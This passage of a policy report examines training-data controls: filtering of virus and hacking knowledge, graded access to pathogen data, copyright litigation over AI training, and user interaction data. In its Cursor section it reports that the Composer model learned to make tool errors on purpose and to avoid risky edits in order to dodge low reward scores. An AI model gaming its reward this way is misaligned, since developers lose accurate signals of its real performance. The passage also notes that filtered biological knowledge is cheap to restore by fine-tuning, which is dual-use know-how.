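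Maiwald's team estimates that the compute for such an attack still costs only about $50 per run. In their own experiment, they trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for the filtered versions. They scored each model on how well it ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it, while the score on other proteins rose by about 0.23 in both versions. The filter therefore worked as intended, but further training on the missing viruses almost entirely restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this training took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which cost less than $80 and is far below any compute threshold.

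The two experiments differ in how easily an attacker could get the data. The viral sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would pay for little more than chip time. O'Brien's team argues that good material on actual weapons would be much harder to assemble than the harmless substitute they used. Filtering therefore protects a model only to the extent that the missing data is hard to get, which is a strong argument for combining it with access controls.

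Researchers have also tried changing the model to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. O'Brien's team had another AI model rewrite the biology documents with false information and added the results to the training data. This did not substantially suppress the knowledge, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers can use the excluded data to make a model resist later training on that subject.

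### Hacking and general coding skill

Moonshot applied filtering to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The company had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning environments. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained without the removal.

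Its in-house test used real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, explains that the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It then had up to three attempts to write an exploit that ran its own code on the target and retrieved a hidden string. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

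| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the new model would have scored about 57 points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about one-sixth. Score differences near 100% can understate differences in ability, so it helps to estimate the chance of success on a single attempt. If all tasks were equally hard and the three attempts independent, the removal would have lowered that chance from about 54% to 43%, compared with about 13% for K3.

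Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from general coding skill. To write an exploit, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, notice where it goes wrong and try inputs until one works. Fixing ordinary bugs gives practice in all three. A filter can remove documents about hacking, but removing the underlying skill would make the model worse at programming. Biological knowledge is easier to remove because a model can't work out most facts about a virus from general reading.

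The experiment doesn't show what filtering from the start would do. According to the launch post on the Kimi website, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, so the new filter could not remove what K3 had already learned in pretraining. The filter may also have missed some security material. A score of 81% does not mean the model could break into eight in ten programs, since real attackers do not usually start with a hint.

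Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing an open-weight model that set a new record for hacking. By its own account it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model scored higher. But attackers can choose the strongest model available, so reducing one model's hacking ability helps only if that model would otherwise have been the strongest. Moonshot also gave no evidence about how hard it would be to train the ability back in.

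### Graded access to biological data

Biology is therefore the more promising field for controls on data. Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), propose sorting data on pathogens into five levels, according to how much each type would help a model gain dangerous abilities. The controls would become stricter at each level. Hausenloy's team lists possible controls, including licences, background checks, paid access and limits on publication. A simpler system with three levels might look like this:

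| Type of data | Who would hold it | Who could train on it |
|---|---|---|
| General biology, and viruses that do not infect people | Public archives | Anyone |
| Genetic sequences of viruses that infect people | Public archives with registered accounts | Users who prove their identity |
| New measurements of what makes a dangerous pathogen more harmful | A secure national archive | Approved researchers, on the archive's own computers |

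Laboratories already treat pathogens themselves in a similar way, sorting them into four biosafety levels with stricter rules on equipment and training at each higher level. In the United States, a laboratory must also register with the government before keeping the most dangerous microbes and toxins. The FBI screens the people who will handle them, and the laboratory must keep an inventory.

American rules for nuclear research are stricter. The law treats information on the design of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" from the moment someone creates it, and people need a security clearance and a work reason to see it. The pathogen rules are a better model for biological data, because vaccine developers and public health laboratories need to use much of it. Neither precedent fits perfectly, because secrecy is only one of several barriers to those weapons. A bomb also requires uranium or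 plutonium, and a biological attack requires the microbe. A developer who copies a file of training data has everything that the original holder had.

A national archive could vet applicants and resist professional hackers better than the laboratory that produced the data, since few university departments are equipped to do either. Health agencies already run archives of human genetic records that only approved researchers can use. A single archive would be a more tempting target for thieves, and scientists abroad might not trust its decisions. Both problems are manageable if researchers send their programs to the archive and take away only the results. Trained models are also results, but they carry much of what was in the data, so the archive would need a special rule for them. It could test each model before releasing it, or let researchers use the model only on the archive's computers.

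AI companies could also limit who gets dangerous knowledge from their models. O'Brien's team suggests that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. Maiwald's team describes a training method that concentrates risky knowledge in a small part of a model's parameters. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep it for vetted users.

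To trace leaks, the archive could give each recipient a slightly different copy. If it wrote each of 20 unimportant entries in one of two equivalent forms, it could make 2^20, or more than a million, distinguishable copies and trace a leaked file to its recipient. However, two recipients who compared their files would find about half of the marked entries and could mix the two versions to hide the source. If a thief trained a model on the file and never published the file itself, investigators would have to look for traces in the model, which is much harder. Having researchers work on the archive's computers, with a log of what they do, is simpler and probably more reliable.

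### Objections and replies

Much of the data is already public. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had based largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A government that tried to withdraw viral sequences today would face the same problem with far more copies. Restricting new data is more realistic, because a laboratory can still decide who receives measurements it has not published. The protection this gives depends on how much future measurements add to what is already available, which is hard to predict.

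A second difficulty is that a user can give a filtered model the missing information. O'Brien's team tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the abstract came with the question. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this. But no defence the team tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts. The team argues that a person who can search for a paper can also read it, so the model adds little. That is convincing when one paper holds the answer, but less so when a user needs help to combine and interpret dozens of them. Unlike filtering, access controls help in either case if the most dangerous papers never become public.

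Restrictions could also harm the people who defend against these threats. Vaccine designers want to know how a virus may mutate, and the filtered protein models were worse at predicting this. Moonshot makes the same point about security, arguing that open models can help organisations check old code that rarely gets a professional review. Graded access works reasonably well for large, established institutions, but a small clinic, or a laboratory in a country without an approved archive, may wait months for permission or never get it. Archives should therefore set deadlines for decisions, allow appeals, and release data quickly during an outbreak.

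People also disagree about what is dangerous. The same word can belong to different fields, as "virus" does in medicine and computer security, and the same experiment can help to make a vaccine or a weapon. O'Brien's team used an existing test instead of trying to settle the boundary. Rathi and Radford found that an unreliable classifier could still filter well if they set it to remove more text and trained with enough compute. But removing more text also removes more legitimate science, and their finding doesn't settle who should decide what counts as dangerous. A short public list of data types, regularly reviewed by both biologists and security experts, would be easier to defend than a general ban on "harmful" material.

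Some researchers also doubt filtering because a model may need to know about bad things to avoid them. O'Brien's team cites two studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick. They suspect that this applies to tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere, but not to precise scientific knowledge. Rathi and Radford's results support that suspicion. After training to refuse medical questions, their model with medical tokens removed from its original training data refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model with whole medical documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

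### Whether a general shortage of data helps

A shortage of ordinary text changes how much developers want data on pathogens and whether they can replace it, but it does not make that data scarcer.

In the text-limited case, developers might resist filtering because they want to keep every page, but filtering would reduce general ability only slightly. Under the Chinchilla formula, losing 8.4% of a fixed stock of text raises the text penalty by about 2.5%, which increases loss by less than 0.001 for a developer with 300 trillion tokens. Scientific ability would suffer more because the discarded pages are mostly scientific, and this makes token filtering more attractive. Developers would also look harder for unused collections, including laboratory archives, and might offer good prices for them. Scarcity would make controls on access more effective, because a developer that failed to get a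 collection could not replace it, provided the holders are bound by rules that apply whatever price they are offered.

Restrictions would work less well in the synthetic-data case, especially for hacking. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer with enough chips can have its model attack practice programs and train on the successes. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks before the extra post-training, which is more than enough to start that process. If hacking data were withheld, the developer would mainly need more compute. Checking a claim about a virus usually takes a laboratory experiment, although better simulations may eventually replace some of that work. Restrictions on biological measurements should therefore be more effective, for much the same reason as in the private-data case.

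Even in biology, distillation could give developers knowledge from restricted data they never had access to. Hausenloy's team considers systems the rules don't cover to be the main danger here. One unfiltered open-weight model with strong biological knowledge could pass that knowledge to every developer who wanted it, so a government that restricts the data also needs rules on releasing models trained on it.

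## Using copyright to control access to human work

Copyright covers most of the ordinary text that models learn from, whereas controls on pathogen data would apply to a few small collections. Authors get copyright automatically when they write something original. Legislators did not design it to regulate AI, but it gives millions of authors and publishers some right to refuse use of their work. That right would become more valuable if human text became the scarce input.

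### Why training involves copying

Copyright lets an owner control who copies a work. It protects the author's expression, such as the wording of a news report, but not the facts, which anyone may use. A person can read a book without copying it, but a developer can't train a model on it without making copies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic copied chosen books from a central library, removed headers and page numbers, and converted the text into tokens, which it copied many more times during training. The authors who sued also argued that the finished model contained compressed copies of their books, which the judge assumed was true for the sake of argument.

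Whether a developer needs permission depends on the country. American courts apply a test called fair use, which has four factors:

- **Purpose.** A judge asks whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original.
- **Type of work.** Novels get more protection than factual writing.
- **Amount.** The developer should copy no more than its purpose reasonably requires.
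- **Market effect.** Copying that replaces sales of the original counts heavily against the developer.

Copyright owners had filed more than forty American suits against developers of generative AI by the time Wolters Kluwer's *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* appeared, and fair use was the main defence. Judges weigh the fair use factors together in each case, so neither side can be sure of the outcome before a ruling.

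The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable, such as an instruction in the file that web crawlers check. The AI Act requires developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

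| Place | When a developer may copy for training | How an owner can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| United States | When a court would find fair use | By suing and winning |
| European Union | When it has lawful access and the owner has not opted out | By a machine-readable opt-out, except against research organisations |
| Japan | When the aim is not to enjoy the work's expression | By showing that the copying unreasonably harms the owner's interests |
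| Singapore | When it has lawful access and copies for computer analysis | By denying access, since a contract cannot exclude the right |

### Two rulings in California

Judge William Alsup's decision in *Bartz*, on 23 June 2025, depended on how Anthropic had obtained its books. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. In 2024 it began buying printed books instead, often second-hand. It spent many millions of dollars to buy millions of books, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

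Alsup judged each use separately. He found that training was fair use and compared the model to a reader who learns to write from good books. The authors did not allege that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had given users copies of their work, and he said the case would have been different if it had. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital file replaced one paper copy and stayed inside the company. He found that keeping the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought the books, and it kept the files even after deciding not to train on them.

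The authors also argued that Anthropic had deprived them of a market for training licences. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it. On this view, a developer that has bought a copy of a book owes nothing more for training on it, even if good books become scarce.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, reached a similar result for very different reasons. Thirteen authors, mostly famous novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate sites and training on them. Chhabria warned in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* that training without permission will be illegal "in many circumstances". He was concerned about market dilution, in which a model trained on novels helps people produce so many competing novels that the originals lose sales, even if none of the new novels copies an old one.

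Meta still won. Chauvet and Lam (2025) explain in *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* that Chhabria considered the training so transformative that the plaintiffs needed a decisive win on market harm, and that they offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) quotes a passage in which Chhabria suggests that with better evidence they might even have won on fair use without a trial.

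The two judges also disagreed about the downloads. According to Mondaq, Chhabria treated them as a step towards training and did not assess them separately. But McDonald Hopkins' *Meta wins narrow fair use battle on behalf of AI developers* notes that claims over Meta's alleged downloading of pirated books continued. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) points out that neither group of authors showed that a model had reproduced their work, and both had little or no evidence of lost sales, so later plaintiffs now know what they need to prove.

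Judge Chhabria thought AI companies would "figure out a way to compensate" copyright owners if they needed the works as much as they said. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) objects that the cost and logistics of such a market might be prohibitive. Whether the market is feasible will matter a good deal if training text runs short.

### The ruling against ROSS Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a rival service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion.

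In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court upheld a ruling that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 Westlaw headnotes. ROSS had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the contractor graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's staff based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the passages they marked "great" were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

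The purpose of the product decided the case. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that ROSS's users never saw a headnote, but the court found the use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS also advertised its service as a replacement for Westlaw. It could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions but used the headnotes because they were quicker, and the court wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

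ROSS's system did not generate text, and the court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning against generative AI almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court damaged fair use and misapplied merger, the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea when there are only a few ways to express it.

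The ruling threatens companies that train on a publisher's material to build a direct substitute for it, such as a medical reference service trained on a competitor's entries. It threatens general chatbots much less, because their purposes overlap only slightly with those of any one book. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters.

### European judgments

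European courts have concentrated on whether an exception covers the copying and whether a finished model is itself a copy.

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued the non-profit LAION in Hamburg for downloading one of his pictures to check it against its caption while building a public dataset of images. The regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the exception for scientific research, which owners can't opt out of. A higher court upheld the result in December 2025. It also found that a ban in ordinary English in a photo agency's terms of use did not count as a machine-readable opt-out in 2021, when LAION made its copy. Owners who relied on such notices may have failed to protect older material.

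GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, won a stronger judgment against OpenAI in Munich in November 2025. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that storing them in its parameters counted as copying, and that the data mining exception did not cover such copies.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. English law allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so Getty might have had a good claim if the training had happened in Britain. Getty dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place there. The judge then rejected Getty's argument that the model was an unlawful copy imported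 from abroad, because the model's parameters did not store the pictures.

These two judgments matter for frontier development beyond their own facts. If a model is a copy, courts in any country that takes that view can stop its sale there, wherever the developer trained it. If it isn't, owners can challenge only the training, and a developer can choose where to train. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answers bind national courts, whether training counts as copying and whether the data mining exception covers it.

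### What American courts have yet to decide

Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported on 5 November that US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending that month. Plaintiffs also kept filing new suits. Music publishers filed most of the new suits in August, according to Kim (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026*.

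In February the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw judges converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative but disagreeing sharply on other issues, and it expected no final answers that year. A developer planning a large training run in 2027 therefore has to estimate its legal risk without an appeals court ruling on a model like its own.

### What the Anthropic settlement cost

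After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library and settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them.

Ohio State University Libraries (2026) attributes the company's settlement to the risk of statutory damages under American law. An owner who registered a work in time can ask for these damages without proving lost sales. They range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, the total could be anywhere from about $360 million to about $72 billion.

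The $1.5 billion settlement is a large sum for authors but modest for a frontier developer, equal to about one month of Anthropic's average spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It is much larger relative to spending on data. It was one and a half times the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on reinforcement learning environments in a year, and about a fifth of Depue's estimate of what the whole industry pays data vendors annually.

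Under the settlement, Anthropic paid for past piracy but got no licence for future training. It must also destroy the pirated files (News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM, *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement*, 2026). This probably does Anthropic little harm, because it had already bought and scanned millions of books, including the plaintiffs', and could keep its trained models.

### The price at which copyright would slow a developer

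Licence fees slow development only if they take a noticeable share of the money a company would otherwise spend on compute, researchers and data. The table compares some possible totals with Anthropic's compute spending of about $1.5 billion a month.

| Text licensed | Price | Total | Equivalent in compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 482,000 books | $3,000 a book | $1.5 billion | 1 month |
| 5 million books | $3,000 a book | $15 billion | 10 months |
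| 250 billion web pages | 1 cent a page | $2.5 billion | Under 2 months |
| 250 billion web pages | 10 cents a page | $25 billion | 17 months |

The *Bartz* settlement suggests which rows of the table are realistic. A model trained only on books would need millions of them, while one trained on the usual mixture of data would need hundreds of thousands. At the settlement price, a developer using the mixture would pay roughly what Anthropic paid. That would be a large expense, but the developer could buy the licence once and use the books for several models. Fees would begin to slow a leading developer if they reached $3,000 for every book in a collection of millions, or several cents for every page on the web. A start-up with $100 million could not afford the fees in any row.

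Courts award damages years after the training, and a rich company can budget for them. The exception is the statutory maximum for wilful copying, which for Anthropic would be $72 billion, or about four years of its compute spending at the 2026 rate. An order to destroy a dataset hurts only a developer that can't replace the data lawfully. Anthropic could replace printed books by buying them, but a developer that lost a private archive might have no substitute.

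An injunction against a model is the strongest remedy, because it stops sales however much the developer offers to pay. To resume sales, the developer would have to remove the disputed works, repeat the pretraining run and redo the post-training. That might take a few months, during which rivals would gain some of its customers. But American judges don't grant injunctions automatically. They consider whether money would be an adequate remedy, and payments of $3,000 a book make it easier to argue that it would.

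### The market that scarcity creates

Some copyright owners have sold licences without waiting for the courts. The Wall Street Journal valued News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years. Reuters put Reddit's agreement with Google at about $60 million a year. Later in 2024, the publisher HarperCollins agreed to let Microsoft train on some of its non-fiction books for $5,000 a title over three years, with half going to the author. That is more than Anthropic paid per pirated book in its settlement, though the settlement covered nearly half a million books and HarperCollins was licensing only selected titles.

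A data shortage would make exclusive licences more attractive to buyers, because rivals could not get the same text elsewhere. Barber and Denain found that developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to a reinforcement learning environment. If publishers could charge the same premium, an exclusive sale would earn more than selling to every buyer if there were three buyers, but not if there were ten. Exclusive deals therefore become more likely as the number of frontier developers falls, and each deal makes it harder for a new competitor to start. To protect competition, regulators could limit exclusivity for large archives without changing copyright law.

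The option of buying and scanning books limits what copyright owners can charge for licences, at least if other American judges follow Alsup. Anthropic's Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, wrote to major publishers about licences in 2024 but let the talks lapse, and his team bought printed books in bulk. If buying and scanning a used book costs $10, five million would cost $50 million, about what Anthropic spends on compute in a day. A publisher can't easily charge $3,000 for a licence in that case, and authors would get nothing from the second-hand sales.

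This ceiling applies only to works that people can buy outright. A newspaper's digital archive or a scientific database usually comes with a contract, which can forbid training. Unpublished manuscripts and company manuals are not for sale. As text became scarcer, developers would probably scan more old printed material, while publishers would have more reason to release new work only through services they control.

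Websites can also refuse to serve crawlers. Most use a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers the owner doesn't want. Crawlers can ignore it, so some owners also use technical barriers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and started a trial that lets sites charge crawlers for each page they request. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that robots.txt rules fully closed off to crawlers about 5% of the text in one widely used web collection, but more than 28% of the text from its most important, regularly updated sources. Most of those restrictions appeared within a year.

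Blocking crawlers protects new pages better than old ones, which many companies have already copied. Owners of frequently updated material, such as news and technical forums, therefore have more bargaining power than owners of old essays. Blocking can also hurt public-interest users, such as a historian's archive or a small research group, which may be blocked too and unable to pay for access.

### The case for using copyright as a brake

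Because copyright already exists and private owners enforce it at their own expense, a government would not need to create a new agency or define a frontier model. Owners around the world hold parts of the supply of human work, so a developer can't remove the constraint by lobbying one regulator or striking one deal.

Lawsuits can also uncover information that public summaries of training content omit. In *Bartz*, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet of the data mixtures behind several models and then demanded it back, a dispute that was unresolved when Alsup ruled. The case made public how many pirated books the company had, how it bought printed books, and why engineers preferred well-edited writing. Much of this evidence stays under seal, and plaintiffs look for copied novels rather than signs of dangerous abilities. Still, a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to keep careful records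 of its data, and a safety regulator could later use those records.

Some copyright owners could attach safety conditions to their licences. A publisher of virology journals might license its papers only to developers that filter out hazardous ones or restrict the resulting model to vetted users. A fairly small number of companies publish a large share of scientific journals, so this is more practical than seeking similar conditions from many individual authors. But many papers are free to read under licences that already allow reuse, and copyright does not stop a developer from restating a paper's facts in new words.

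### Why copyright is a poor safety rule

Copyright's weak protection of facts is a serious problem here, because the most dangerous knowledge is factual. Copyright protects the words of a comic poem more strongly than a table showing which mutations help a virus spread. Strict enforcement could therefore keep good prose out of training data while barely reducing what models learn about hacking and pathogens. It would slow harmless and dangerous models alike, and only to the extent that they used protected text.

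The legal costs also fall hardest on small companies. ROSS closed in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation, five years before the appeal court's ruling. Anthropic settled over nearly half a million books and kept growing. An incumbent can pay lawyers, buy a library and sign exclusive licences, each of which makes competing with it more expensive. The survivors would be the wealthiest companies, and wealth is only loosely related to how careful a company is. Some supporters of slower AI development might still accept a market with fewer developers, since regulators could watch them more closely.

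Copyright law also differs between countries. A developer can train a model where the law is more permissive, such as Japan or Singapore, and sell it elsewhere. The London judgment shows how hard it can be to challenge training that took place abroad. The EU tries to close this gap by applying its opt-out rule to every developer that sells in Europe, but it cannot easily inspect a training run in another country. An American court could order an American company to stop training on certain books while a Chinese competitor continued to use them. Open-weight models make enforcement harder still, because people would already have downloaded copies by the time a court ruled.

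Courts are also slow. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and the appeal court rejected ROSS's appeal in 2026. In that time, the field went from GPT-3 to models that can do a day's programming. A court can award damages over a model that the company stopped selling years ago, but it can rarely stop the company from releasing its next model.

Collective licensing would fix some of these problems but make copyright even less useful for slowing AI. A collecting society like GEMA can sell one licence for millions of works and share the money among their owners, so authors would be paid and small developers could buy access without thousands of negotiations. It would also replace many separate vetoes with a single price, which would suit frontier developers. Governments should probably adopt it anyway, because paying authors is a much better reason for copyright than slowing AI.

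### If human text can't be replaced

Copyright would have the most force in the text-limited case, but even then owners would have to withhold a great deal of text. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much. If owners withheld some of the text from the developer in the earlier example, who has 300 trillion tokens and 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, the developer could reach the same loss by training a larger model on the rest.

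| Share of text withheld | Model size needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 trillion parameters | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Half | 2.4 times larger | 1.2 times more |
| Three-quarters | 12 times larger | 3.1 times more |
| Seven-eighths | 11,000 times larger | 1,400 times more |

If a developer loses half the text, the text penalty rises from 0.036 to 0.044, and the developer can make up the difference with about a fifth more training compute. Losing three-quarters takes much more compute to offset, and losing seven-eighths is effectively impossible to offset. Longpre's figures suggest that robots.txt had closed far less than half of the web's text by 2024, and developers still hold older copies of much of it.

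The same calculation gives a rough value for ordinary text. If the original run costs $2 billion, a fifth more compute costs about $400 million. That is less than $3 per million tokens for the 150 trillion withheld tokens, or about 35 cents for a book of 125,000 tokens. The true value is higher because a larger model also costs more to run for every customer. Books are also worth more than average web pages, and Anthropic's engineers valued them for their good writing. But these corrections would have to multiply the 35 cents by thousands to reach $3,000.

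Owners would get a better price by acting together. A publisher with 1% of the text could lower a model's loss by only about 0.0001, which a developer might not notice, while a group with three-quarters of it could demand billions. Competition law normally forbids sellers to coordinate, though governments make exceptions for collecting societies. Copyright could therefore be a real constraint in the text-limited case only if owners were well organised, courts rejected fair use and the scanning route closed, all in the main countries where developers train. That combination seems unlikely.

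### If models can write the substitute

If synthetic data can replace human work, copyright owners have much less power. The court in *Bartz* accepted that Anthropic could have trained without books by paying writers to produce good prose, engineers to improve poor examples, and larger energy bills for extra training. A developer will not pay more for a licence than a substitute costs. At $20 per million tokens, a strong model could write a book-length text for $2.50, so a $3,000 licence would have to offer something the model can't supply.

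Developers still need some human text to start from, and rewriting it does not clearly avoid copyright restrictions. A program that turns a web page into questions and answers first copies the page, which raises the same fair use question as training on it directly. The new version may also infringe if it stays close to the original wording. The ROSS case is an unfavorable precedent for developers because the contractor's staff turned someone else's editorial work into training questions by hand, much as rewriting models now do. ROSS did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying, so buying rewritten text from a vendor may not protect a developer either.

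Better synthetic data could also weaken a developer's legal defence. Alsup excused the copying of whole books partly because training reasonably required so much text, while the Third Circuit counted the availability of a free alternative against ROSS. If a model can write good substitutes, an owner can argue that the developer copied human work because it was easier, whereas a developer with no substitute can more easily argue that copying was necessary. Owners may therefore have their strongest case when developers need their work least, although judges could still excuse the copying because training is so transformative.

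Copyright also offers little control over the generated text itself. American law requires a human author, so a passage that a model writes on its own has no copyright owner. A company that wants to stop rivals from training on its model's answers has to rely mainly on contract terms, which are hard to enforce. Yu and Xiong's experiments suggest that rewriting can also make one licensed collection last much longer. A publisher should therefore state whether a licence covers rewriting, and for how many models, because a single sale might otherwise supply training data for every later model the buyer makes.

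## Setting rules for user, workplace and expert data

Copyright mainly concerns published work. Much of the data frontier developers now want has never been public, such as a programmer's corrections to a model's code, the order in which an accountant opens files, or a hospital's patient notes. Privacy, employment and competition law already govern this data, though legislators wrote those laws with advertisers, employers and monopolies in mind.

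### Who holds the data

AI companies hold the largest collections of records of people working with AI. GitHub, the software archive owned by Microsoft, says it may collect data from users of its coding assistant, Copilot, including the suggestions they accept or change, the code around their cursor, file names, how they move through a project, and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Unlike the finished code on a public web page, these records show someone deciding whether code is good enough.

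Employers hold emails, spreadsheets and support tickets, and can record the screens of the staff who produce them. The owners of popular office software can see similar work across thousands of employers. Google owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets, and SemiAnalysis notes that Google's product managers know how hundreds of millions of people use such products. OpenAI, by contrast, bought copies of hundreds of websites for its agent to practise on. SemiAnalysis expects Google to train on its users' behaviour eventually and thinks internal politics is a bigger obstacle than technology.

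Vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake hire professionals to write tasks, solutions and grading rubrics. More than 35 smaller companies build reinforcement learning environments, most of them start-ups with fewer than 20 staff and at most three customers. Some software makers also work directly with AI companies. Barber and Denain cite Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and think such partners often help build the training tasks.

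### How a product's users improve its next version

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, provides the best-documented example. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor's own model, Composer, learns from customers:

1. Cursor gives customers the current version of the model.
2. Its software records how they respond, for example whether they keep an edit or send an annoyed follow-up, and turns billions of tokens of these interactions into scores.
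3. Training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
4. Engineers run the new version through a set of tests and release it if it has not become noticeably worse.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison of versions with real users, edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. An earlier Cursor model, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, improved more. Cursor reports that it made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

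The Cursor team did this because a simulated environment can copy a computer fairly well but not the person using it. Compute cannot easily produce this kind of data, which is also noisy. Cursor at first threw away attempts in which its model, Composer, used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make such errors on purpose when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a low score. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers had to notice and fix both problems.

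Grok 4.5, a much larger model that Cursor trained with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has since used the same source. It came out in July 2026. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers work with AI agents. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) reports that the company claimed the model beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, though not the largest and latest. Outsiders cannot tell how much the Cursor data contributed, because the training also included research papers, science problems and new reinforcement learning tasks. GitHub provides separate evidence that such data helps. After it trained on interaction data from Microsoft's employees, users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages, but it published no figures.

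The five-hour cycle is a problem for any regulator that tests finished models. If testing takes two weeks, Cursor could replace the tested version 67 times in that period. Each change is small, but hundreds of them could add up to a different model. A regulator would need to repeat its tests at intervals or require a new test once a model has changed by a set amount.

### The rules that already apply

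Five kinds of rule affect how quickly a developer can collect this data, and one of them mostly helps it.

| Rule | Effect on a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Legal basis and purpose limits in European privacy law | Slows the use of personal records, especially medical ones |
| Consumer terms that allow training by default | Speed up collection from individual users |
| No-retention contracts | Keep out many of the most valuable professional records |
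| Workplace monitoring law | Favours developers with many staff in the United States |
| Limits on moving data across borders | Add cost, or make the developer train in the region |

### Privacy law in Europe

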